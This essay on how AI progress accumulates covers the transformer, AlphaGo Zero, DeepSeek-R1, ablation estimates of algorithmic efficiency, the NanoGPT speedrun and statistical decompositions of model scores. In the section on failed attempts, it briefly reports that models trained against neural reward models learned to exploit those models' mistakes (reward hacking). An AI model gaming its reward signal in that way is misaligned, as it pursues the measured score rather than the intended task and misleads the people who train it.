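Until 2017, the best translation programs were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention, which lets the program weigh every word of the original sentence by its relevance to the next word of the translation. Over the next few years, researchers mostly modified attention or applied it to new tasks, according to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of the technique.

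Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept attention and dropped the recurrent network. In their design, the transformer, every word has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The program compares one word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

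Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the shares. Vaswani and colleagues point out that this is an existing form of attention except for the division by √d, which keeps the numbers from growing too large for training to work well.

The transformer dropped recurrence for speed. A recurrent network must finish one word before starting the next, so a 50-word sentence takes 50 steps in a row, however many chips are available. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) also describes this as a bottleneck. Other teams had tried to avoid it with convolutional networks, but these needed more operations to connect words that were further apart. A transformer layer connects every pair of words directly and processes all the words at once.

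Attention had already been used without recurrence before the transformer. In 2016, Ankur Parikh and three colleagues used it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of those colleagues, Jakob Uszkoreit, then proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention in translation and started the transformer project. The transformer also reused dropout, the division into an encoder that reads and a decoder that writes, and residual connections. Residual connections, which Kaiming He and colleagues had introduced for image recognition, add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer only has to learn a correction.

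The table compares systems that translate from English to German. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones.

| System | BLEU | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system, September 2016 | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best earlier single network, January 2017 | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best earlier combination of several networks | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
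| Small transformer, June 2017 | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer, June 2017 | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The first row is the research version of the system behind the "single leap" Google announced in 2016. The large transformer scored 3.8 points higher than that system with the same training compute. The small transformer beat every earlier system with less than a twentieth of the compute used by the best combination.

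Still, the jump in translation quality was small. The best score by a single network had risen 1.4 points in the four months to January 2017, and the transformer raised it another 2.4 in the following five. That is about two months ahead of the trend, though the trend is very short, and far less than the 26 points already achieved. Faster training mattered more in the long run, because it made much larger language models practical.

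The paper also reports tests in which the researchers changed individual parts of the small model. The transformer runs eight sets of attention side by side, and using only one lowered the translation score by 0.9 BLEU points. Removing dropout, a training method borrowed from earlier work, lowered it by 1.2. Dropout therefore mattered slightly more on this test than one of the main new features, though the comparison doesn't measure the value of removing recurrence.

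### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero is a Go program from DeepMind. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain how it learned from games against itself, starting with random moves:

1. In each position, a neural network estimates how promising every move is and who will probably win.
2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates to explore 1,600 possible continuations. It usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
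3. The program plays the whole game in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates of moves come closer to the search's choices, and its forecast comes closer to the actual result.

The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produces better games to learn from. At each point, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

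where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's first estimate, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and c is a constant. A move that looks good to the network gets early attention, but it has to keep producing good results.

Almost every part of AlphaGo Zero had a precedent. Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search for Go in 2006, and the formula that selects moves during the search is a variant of one from 2011. Programs for checkers and backgammon had learned from self-play decades earlier. Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues had trained a network to imitate a tree search in Atari games, but their search never used the trained network, so it didn't improve. DeepMind used the trained network to guide the search that produced its next training data. It also stopped using the human games and hand-designed descriptions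 of positions that earlier versions had relied on.

The researchers trained four networks on the same games to measure how much the new network design contributed. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one network to choose moves and another to judge positions. Replacing its convolutional design with one that used residual connections, an idea borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks into one added around 600 more.

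DeepMind also rated the different versions of AlphaGo against one another.

| Program | Elo rating | Learned from human games first | New network and training loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | 3,144 | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | 3,739 | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 | No | Yes |

DeepMind (2017) highlighted AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee in its announcement. Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master is more informative because Master had the same network design and training algorithm, but also used human games and hand-designed features. Master had already gained 1,119 of the 1,446 Elo points between Lee and Zero. The remaining 327 may not come entirely from dropping human knowledge, since the paper doesn't report whether Master had as much training as Zero, which trained for 40 days.

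AlphaGo Zero is a stronger example of a jump ahead of the trend than AlexNet or the transformer. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that it was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He lowered the lead to about ten years to account for better hardware and for ratings that probably exaggerate differences at the top. He attributed the jump to very few people having invested in computer Go before DeepMind did.

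### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on its existing model DeepSeek-V3-Base (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). DeepSeek-V3-Base is a transformer with 671 billion adjustable numbers, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in the training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, so a competitor's work may have helped indirectly.

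The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), was also about a year old. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers and a simple program gives each one a reward. The algorithm then calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An older algorithm needed a second large model to estimate how well an answer was going. GRPO doesn't, because the other answers in the group serve as the comparison.

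The new part was applying this on a large scale without first showing the model examples of human reasoning. An experimental version, R1-Zero, received rewards only for a correct final answer and for using the required format. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

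R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To build the final model, the team returned to the base model and alternated the new training with more conventional methods. The table shows the results on the AIME and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses on ordinary requests.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: rewards for correct answers only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
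| New start: a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Rewards for correct answers added | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| More examples, including general writing | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1: rewards for correct and for helpful answers | 79.8 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero had already achieved almost all of the gain in mathematics, while most of the improvement in ordinary use came with the conventional methods.

R1-Zero gained 62 points in mathematics, four times the base model's score, so it satisfies the sum claim on this test. The trend claim is much weaker, because OpenAI's o1 had appeared shortly before and scored 79.2 percent.

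### How failed attempts help

A failed attempt can help later researchers by ruling out an approach, leaving reusable parts, or showing where the obstacle is. DeepSeek's paper includes a section on unsuccessful attempts, which makes it unusually useful here.

Ruling out an approach is the easiest of these to document. DeepSeek's researchers observed that when a neural network assigns the rewards in large-scale training, the model learns to exploit that network's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. They give this as one reason for using fixed rules to reward R1-Zero's reasoning. For the same reason, they used a neural network to judge helpfulness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

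The team had also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only its result. The team found it hard to define a step and to tell whether one was correct, and the models were also vulnerable to reward hacking. The 2024 paper that introduced the GRPO algorithm had also explored rewards for individual steps. DeepSeek dropped those rewards but kept GRPO, which became central to R1.

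Parts of an older approach can also return after a better one has replaced it. *Modeling Recurrence for Transformer* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) added a small recurrent network to a transformer and got better translations on two standard tests. Recurrent networks had been the leading method for years, so they were hardly a failure, but the example shows that it can be premature to dismiss an idea that has been replaced.

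DeepSeek first tried the new training on small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. As the answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. The team concluded that the base model was too weak, and got large gains after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

One possible reason is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing about how to solve a problem if all 16 answers in a group are wrong, because they all get the same reward. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will produce at least one right answer in only 15 percent of groups, while one that solves it 15 percent of the time will do so in 93 percent.

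The early failures were useful, but model size was probably not the whole obstacle. In a later experiment, the team applied the same kind of training to a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics. It scored 22.3 percent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for a conventionally trained version. A small model could therefore benefit from this training if it was already good enough at mathematics.

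For many failures, nobody can show any influence on later systems. NeuroGo, an early Go program, learned from self-play, as AlphaGo Zero later did, but its network relied on human concepts of the game and it reached only a weak amateur level. Silver and colleagues cite it as earlier work, but they don't say that AlphaGo Zero used any part of it or that its weakness influenced a decision. The same is true of RLGO, another weak program, although Silver had helped build it and must have known its limits.

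It is hard to find good figures on how often AI researchers publish negative results or use other people's. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) instead maps how individual projects developed and gives the reason for each stage. Its map of DeepSeek-R1 includes the two methods the team abandoned. Such maps can contain only failures that somebody wrote down, often from teams that later succeeded. A laboratory that gave up has less reason to publish, so its rivals may repeat its mistakes.

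Published failures can also discourage people from trying methods that would work under other conditions. DeepSeek cautions that its experience doesn't prove that either of the methods it abandoned can't produce good reasoning models.

### Does progress come from throwing knowledge away?

The case histories so far fit the cumulative view fairly well. The best objection is that some of the greatest successes involved discarding what people had accumulated.

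People had spent centuries working out openings and tactics for Go and teaching them to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge and played better than the versions that did. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, October 2017), Yudkowsky argues that this should not have happened if accumulated human knowledge is what keeps AI progress slow. ("Foom" is slang for an extremely fast rise in AI capability.)

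He adds that a single laboratory got far ahead with a fairly simple program, whereas Hanson had expected AI to need many components from many companies. He also says that within about two years, Go programs went from no match for professionals to far stronger than any human, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky says he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, argues more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. He observes that this always helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a general method that uses far more computing power eventually does better. He thinks that in the long run "the only thing that matters" is using computation, because its price keeps falling exponentially.

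Sutton supports this with four histories:

- In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later with search and self-play.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
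- In computer vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed detectors of edges and other features in favour of networks that learn their own.

In all of these cases, he considers much of the earlier effort wasted or even harmful.

One way to test both arguments is to ask whether the discarded work helped to produce its replacement, and in Go some of it did. Hand-designed rules for choosing moves helped programs with tree search first reach a strong amateur level, which gave researchers a reason to keep working on search. AlphaGo Lee started from human games, then improved its judgment of positions over several rounds of self-play. Silver and colleagues describe this repeated self-play as an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero's algorithm.

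But nothing suggests that anyone learned how to write that algorithm from the openings. The researchers also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games. This copy played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. Yudkowsky is therefore right that centuries of knowledge about Go were dispensable once the method existed, but the method still depended on decades of knowledge about search and neural networks. He partly concedes this dependence when he suggests that DeepMind may owe its lead to skill in using existing ideas such as residual networks.

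Go is also an unusually favourable case for AI, because its rules are exact and a program can generate as many games as it needs. Yudkowsky replies that people had the same rules and still needed centuries to learn to play well. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Go is easy, but it doesn't show that AI could replace human knowledge as quickly in medicine or business, where a program can't determine whether it succeeded by applying a rule.

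Sutton's examples are mixed too. Computer vision supports him most clearly. AlexNet did not develop from hand-designed detectors, since convolutional networks are older than the best-known detectors and learn directly from the image. The programs that used such detectors gave AlexNet little beyond a score to beat. In speech recognition, by contrast, the first successful deep learning systems relied on older statistical systems to label the recordings by working out which sound occurred when. Deep Blue, the chess computer of 1997, evaluated positions with rules that its engineers had tuned with a grandmaster's help.

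DeepSeek-R1 partly supports Sutton's lesson, because a general method and a lot of computing power produced better reasoning than human examples had. But Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and DeepSeek could not get search to work. The team had taken the idea from AlphaGo, but a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. When the researchers limited the search to make it manageable, it got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also couldn't train a network to judge unfinished answers well enough to guide the search. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where the boundary lies between problems Sutton's lesson applies to and problems it doesn't. This case suggests that the boundary can differ between search and learning.

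Even if Sutton is entirely right, his argument doesn't support the ideas claim, because he gives most of the credit to cheaper computing, which chipmakers achieved over decades. His argument could support the trend claim in some fields, because computing power can get cheaper for years before somebody finds a good way to use it, and results may then improve suddenly.

### What ancestry can't measure

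A case history can show that a system depended on earlier work, but not how large each contribution was. Even the most abrupt advances depend on earlier work, as nuclear weapons did on decades of physics. The number of works a paper cites doesn't measure their contributions either, because some are cited only for comparison. "Attention Is All You Need" cites 40 works, including both the attention mechanism it built on and rival systems whose results it aimed to beat.

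These four systems are also famous successes, and their papers are the main evidence about what influenced them. Researchers may leave out an influence they have forgotten, or cite a paper they read only after finishing the work.

Credit is hardest to divide when two contributions are both necessary. DeepSeek's large base model scored 15.6 percent on the AIME before the new training, and R1-Zero scored 62 points higher, so the training seems to deserve credit for the whole gain. But the same approach achieved nothing meaningful with the first small models, so the whole gain also seems to be due to the large base model.

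## Experiments that remove innovations one at a time

Experiments can separate the contributions of different innovations better than case histories can, at least for small systems. In an ablation, researchers remove one component from a finished system or replace it with an older version, then retrain the system and measure how much performance it loses.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually compare different kinds of innovation, such as a better network design and a better training procedure, by their compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the benefit of a new method. If a model needs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach some level of performance with the old method and 2 × 10¹⁸ with the new one, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. Adding another method with a gain of 3 would bring the total to 12 if the two worked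 independently. Algorithmic progress is the growth of this total over time.

For language models, the level of performance is usually expressed as a loss, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A loss of 5.3 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200, and a loss of 3.28 means a probability of about 1 in 27. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because what people write is not fully predictable.

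Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate of the total gain from algorithmic progress in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted a formula to results from about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, rather than running ablations. The formula allows a given model size and amount of text to become steadily more effective each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At this rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 is about 22,000 times, a figure that later work quotes for 2012 to 2023.

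In a separate calculation, they estimated that the transformer had a gain of 7.2 times, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the total:

log 7.2 / log 22,000 ≈ 0.20.

It also equals 2.8 halvings of the compute needed, or nearly two years of progress. By these estimates, the field's most famous innovation was a big step, but the other innovations together contributed four times as much.

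Ho and colleagues were cautious about both figures. No comparison in their data showed a gain near 22,000, and they warned that some innovations might help only large models. Their formula also assumes smooth progress, so they recommended experiments to measure particular innovations.

### Putting old parts back into a small transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small transformer on web text, changing one component at a time. The original model had 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. For each version, they retuned the size of the training steps and measured how much compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that all versions achieved.

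| Component | Newer and older version | Gain of the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input | SwiGLU, GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Method of telling the network the order of the words | Rotary, sinusoidal | 1.44 times |
| Point at which the network rescales its numbers | Before, after each main step | 1.87 times |
| Method of rescaling them | RMSNorm, LayerNorm | 1.09 times |
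| Schedule for shrinking the training steps | Cosine, older schedules | under 1.05 times |
| Rule for correcting the network from its errors | AdamW, SGD | 1.67 times |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. To see how they combine, the team also built a "retro" transformer that undid all of them except the last. Based on the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

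The team then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from LSTM to transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. The prediction is too high by a factor of about 2.7 in both comparisons, so nearly all of this shortfall comes from the same small changes.

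Gundlach and colleagues compare ablations to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in the Model T, because nothing else in the car suits it, so the test would exaggerate how much of a century's progress came from engines. Ablations can also exaggerate an innovation's contribution, because engineers have adjusted the rest of a modern network to its modern parts.

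The size of the exaggeration is uncertain. The team calculated the measured gains from curves fitted to many training runs. Single runs give 2.7 instead of 1.33 for the small changes, and 5.9 instead of 7.9 for the whole move from the LSTM. All four figures are below the predictions, but 2.7 is much closer than 1.33 to the predicted 3.55.

The experiments left out some known improvements. Published estimates put the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, at about 2 times. Better training data may give a gain of up to 3 times, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6 times. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76 times, which leaves most of the estimated 22,000 unexplained.

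### Benefits that grow with compute

The explanation Gundlach and colleagues propose is that the largest gains come from scale-dependent innovations, methods whose benefit changes with the amount of compute used. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best results of each kind:

loss = 1.9 + A / Cᵃ.

C is training compute, 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, and A and a are constants. The exponent a determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute increases. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To halve the avoidable part of its loss, the transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute, while the LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 18.

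The advantage was 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times at a loss of 4.4. It would be about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the smaller changes help large and small models about equally.

The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule under which a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

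Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula under which switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's gives an efficiency gain of only 1.2 times at 10²⁰ operations, but 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. Ho and colleagues had calculated a similar gain of 2 to 4 times for the largest models. Only developers who had followed Kaplan's rule could get this gain, and nobody knows how many there were.

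Extended to 2023 compute levels, the estimates multiply to a total of about 3,360 times.

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (scaled by Kaplan's rule) | 352 times | 72 percent |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16 percent |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12 percent |

The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This differs greatly from the earlier estimate, in which the transformer accounted for a fifth. Even if the true total were 22,000 times, a gain of 352 times would still be 59 percent of it on that scale.

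This is the best experimental evidence for the ideas claim. But the 72 percent is for a whole network design, the transformer, which took attention and residual connections from earlier work. The team's baseline, a plain single-layer LSTM, has neither, so part of the credit for replacing it should go to the people who invented those components.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because few people have studied how to train large LSTMs, whereas thousands have spent years tuning transformers. The team did make the comparison fairer by following a strong recipe from 2017, removing a setting that hurt performance, and checking that two layers did worse than one. But some of the transformer's measured advantage could still come from those years of tuning. Similarly, researchers long believed that the older correction rule SGD was much worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025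 study found settings that almost closed the gap.

The extrapolation is a bigger worry. The largest experiments used around 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves by a factor of about 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the estimate changes if the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than they measured. With the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total across this range, so the ranking is much more reliable than the total. Still, Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because it was based on small models, and this study also relies on small models.

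The team did not test training data. Most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, but the makers of one newer dataset reported a tenfold gain. Such improvements could account for much of the gap between 3,360 and 22,000, as could many small innovations. The real gap could also be smaller, since one critic has argued that selection effects inflated the larger figure about tenfold.

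The study also stops in 2023, before the first reasoning models, so the transformer's 72 percent may not apply to later progress. By another estimate, reasoning helps about as much as using 10 times the training compute, although reasoning models also cost more to run.

### Why credit depends on the order

The figures for 2023 also show why nobody can divide credit by adding up gains, because the size of each gain depends on the order in which the changes arrive. If the LSTM's efficiency is set to 1 and the changes arrive in the table's order, efficiency rises to 352, then to about 1,300, then to about 3,360. The transformer adds 351, or 10 percent of the total gain, and the last group of changes adds about 2,060, more than everything before it. In the reverse order, efficiency rises to 2.6, then to about 9.6, and the transformer adds the remaining 3,350, over 99 percent of the total.

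Removing changes from the finished system doesn't solve the problem. The system would lose 99.7 percent of its efficiency without the transformer, 73 percent without Chinchilla's rule, and 62 percent without the other changes, and these losses add up to 234 percent.

Logarithms make the shares add up to 100 percent regardless of the order only if the gains multiply exactly, and the retro transformer results suggest that they don't. In an invented example, method A alone makes training 2 times as efficient, method B alone 1.5 times, and both together 5 times, rather than the 3 times that multiplying their gains would give.

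| | Gain credited to A | Gain credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| A arrives first | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| B arrives first | 3.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Average of both orders | 2.6 times | 1.9 times |

Whichever of A and B arrives later seems more important, and its inventors can truthfully say that it improved efficiency more than the earlier method did. An ablation of the finished system measures each method's gain as if it had arrived last, so it finds gains of 3.3 and 2.5 times. Multiplying these gains gives a total of 8.3 times instead of the actual 5, the same kind of overestimate as in the transformer experiments.

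The last row of the table uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages what each contributor adds across every possible order of adding them. Because these gains multiply, the average is a geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 3.3 for A and of 1.5 × 2.5 for B. The two results multiply to exactly 5, so the method divides the whole gain.

Shapley values are a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but they don't show what would have happened without a particular idea. If two methods are useless alone and valuable together, each gets half the credit, even if anyone could have thought of one of them. Shapley values also average over every order in which the innovations could be added, including orders that make no historical sense, such as tuning transformers before anyone had invented them. With ten innovations, researchers would have to train 1,024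 models, one for each possible combination.

Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by applying Shapley values to their fitted formula. They credited better algorithms with about 25 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-2 in 2019, and larger models and more data with the rest. This method divides credit only between broad causes. The formula assumes steady algorithmic progress, so it can't show whether a few innovations supplied most of that progress.

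### Exponential progress against one reference, none against another

Scale-dependent innovations also make progress harder to measure, because the result depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with the same methods but about four times as much compute each time. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, because the LSTM uses compute less efficiently as the budget grows. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2 times. The table starts from an invented gain of 1,000.

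| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,630 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 2,657 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4,331 times | 2 times |

The developer could announce that its algorithms had become more than four times as efficient in three years, relative to an LSTM, even though it had no new ideas in that time. Both columns are correct. The left column is useful for estimating how much the move away from LSTMs helps today. Since nobody sells large LSTMs, the right column is more relevant to a buyer choosing between this year's model and last year's.

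The same effect makes important ideas hard to recognise. An innovation that improves large models as much as using hundreds of times more compute may help only slightly in a small test, or even make the model worse. The transformer did well from the start, but a laboratory that tests ideas only on small models could reject the next innovation of similar importance.

### Ninety-three records in a public contest

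The NanoGPT speedrun is the clearest record of how small contributions accumulate. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) sets out the task of training a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, as fast as possible, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The code for each record is public, so contestants can start from the previous best. The contest began in May 2024 with a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes. By the end of January 2025, contestants had cut this to about 3 minutes.

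Record times also depend on how efficiently the code uses the chips, so they don't exactly measure compute-equivalent gain. But *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimated how many operations each record run used and found that savings in operations closely tracked savings in time.

In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (October 2026) reported cutting the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds and called this a larger improvement than all earlier ones since 2025 combined. The complete list of earlier records makes this sum claim unusually easy to check.

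| Measure | Newest record | Earlier records since January 2025 | All earlier records since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 6.0 times | 5.4 times | 68 times |
| Seconds saved | 33 | 174 | 2,660 |
| Extra training runs per hour | 447 | 73 | 89 |

Brunborg's claim was about the speed-up, and by that measure it is true only because the count starts in 2025. The claim is false from either starting date if we measure seconds saved, but true even for the whole history of the contest if we measure training runs per hour.

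A modest version of the trend claim holds. At the average pace since January 2025, the record time halved about every nine months, so the new step equaled nearly two years of progress. At the faster average pace since May 2024, it equaled about one year.

Brunborg set the record by using the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens most often follow a given short sequence. The model receives these tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Such tables are among the oldest tools in language modelling, and the previous record also used one in a different form. The new part was using such a large table and building it quickly enough.

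It is less clear what the record means for AI in general. The table helps most with repeated text, such as common phrases, advertisements and famous quotations. On a few passages from books such as *Moby-Dick*, it reduced the loss from around 4 to less than 0.2. This improves the prediction of web text, but a model that reaches the target loss partly by looking up phrases may not be equally good at other tasks.

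Progress from January 2025 until the last two records was gradual. Over 74 records, the time fell from 214 to 68 seconds. All but two of these records saved less than 6 percent, and most saved less than 2 percent. Even these small improvements often combined several changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists individual changes from 2025 that each saved between half a second and three seconds.

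The last two records then made training ten times as fast, compared with about three times for the previous 74. Those two records make progress in the contest look very uneven, partly because the earlier one, which cut the time by 41 percent, combined at least six changes, including a new correction rule, faster arithmetic and a shallower network. If the contestants had submitted these separately, the same progress would have appeared as smaller steps.

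By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast. For METR (2026), one researcher sorted these records by where the ideas came from, with help from an AI model.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times | 55 percent |
| Adapted from earlier work | 3.0 times | 32 percent |
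| Invented in the contest | 1.6 times | 14 percent |

So about six-sevenths of the gain came from ideas that already existed elsewhere. The same researcher also judged how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a 21-fold gain out of the total 31-fold, or nearly 90 percent on a logarithmic scale. Both classifications involve a lot of judgment and leave out the last two large records.

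The size of a speedup was a poor guide to the importance of the idea behind it. METR counts Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network to reduce its errors, as a breakthrough because developers later used it to train large models such as Kimi K2. Muon cut the record time by 21 percent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. A later contestant cut the time by 30 percent, mainly by switching to a newly released software library. Within two weeks of Muon's introduction, two refinements added about as much speed as the original version had.

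These improvements have spread beyond the contest. Andrej Karpathy, who led the original reproduction, estimated that training a model as good as the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun. Part of the 600-fold saving comes from seven years of better chips.

METR points out that the public history contains only ideas that worked, so nobody can tell how many attempts each record took or whether contestants learned from other people's failed attempts. One failure did become useful when an AI agent discovered that the code had been silently ignoring one of its settings for months.

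The speedrun and the ablation study cover different changes, so their results could both be right even though they seem to conflict on whether progress comes from many small steps or a few large ones. The speedrun started with a transformer, so it could not measure the gain from replacing LSTMs. It also keeps the target and the hardware fixed, which hides any benefit that appears only at larger scale. The ablation study tested a short list of well-known changes and would have missed most of what the speedrun contestants found. The two results would be consistent if the field occasionally makes a large design change and then spends years refining it.

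It is only partly known whether the small improvements still help at larger scale. Jordan expects some of them not to, but applied the October 2024 methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as the original. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, whereas Karpathy's version cost $576. The methods therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, whereas they had made the small model about 3.5 times as fast to train.

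## Statistical estimates of what compute, shared methods and company methods contribute

Laboratory ablations are too small to include the commercial models that people describe as leaps, but statistical comparisons can include them. Researchers collect the test scores, release dates and training compute of many models, then estimate how much each factor contributes to the differences in scores. This matters for the ideas claim, because if a new system is better mainly because its developer used more compute, most of the gain doesn't come from its new ideas.

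### Four sources of a model's score

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and corrected them for random guessing. Their equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is the score as a fraction, so y / (1 − y) is the odds of a right answer, and the left side is the logarithm of those odds, or log-odds. β₀ is a constant. The other terms stand for four sources of performance:

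- Scaling (β · log₁₀ c): c is training compute, which the team calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.
- Shared progress (δ): a bonus that every model released in the same period receives. The team divided the two and a half years into three periods.
- Company methods (ν): a fixed bonus for each of ten major developers, and for groups of smaller ones. This is the "secret sauce" of the title.
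- Model-specific factors (ε): whatever the other terms leave unexplained, including special tuning, lucky experiments and errors in the data.

The estimate for β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50 percent to 69 percent.

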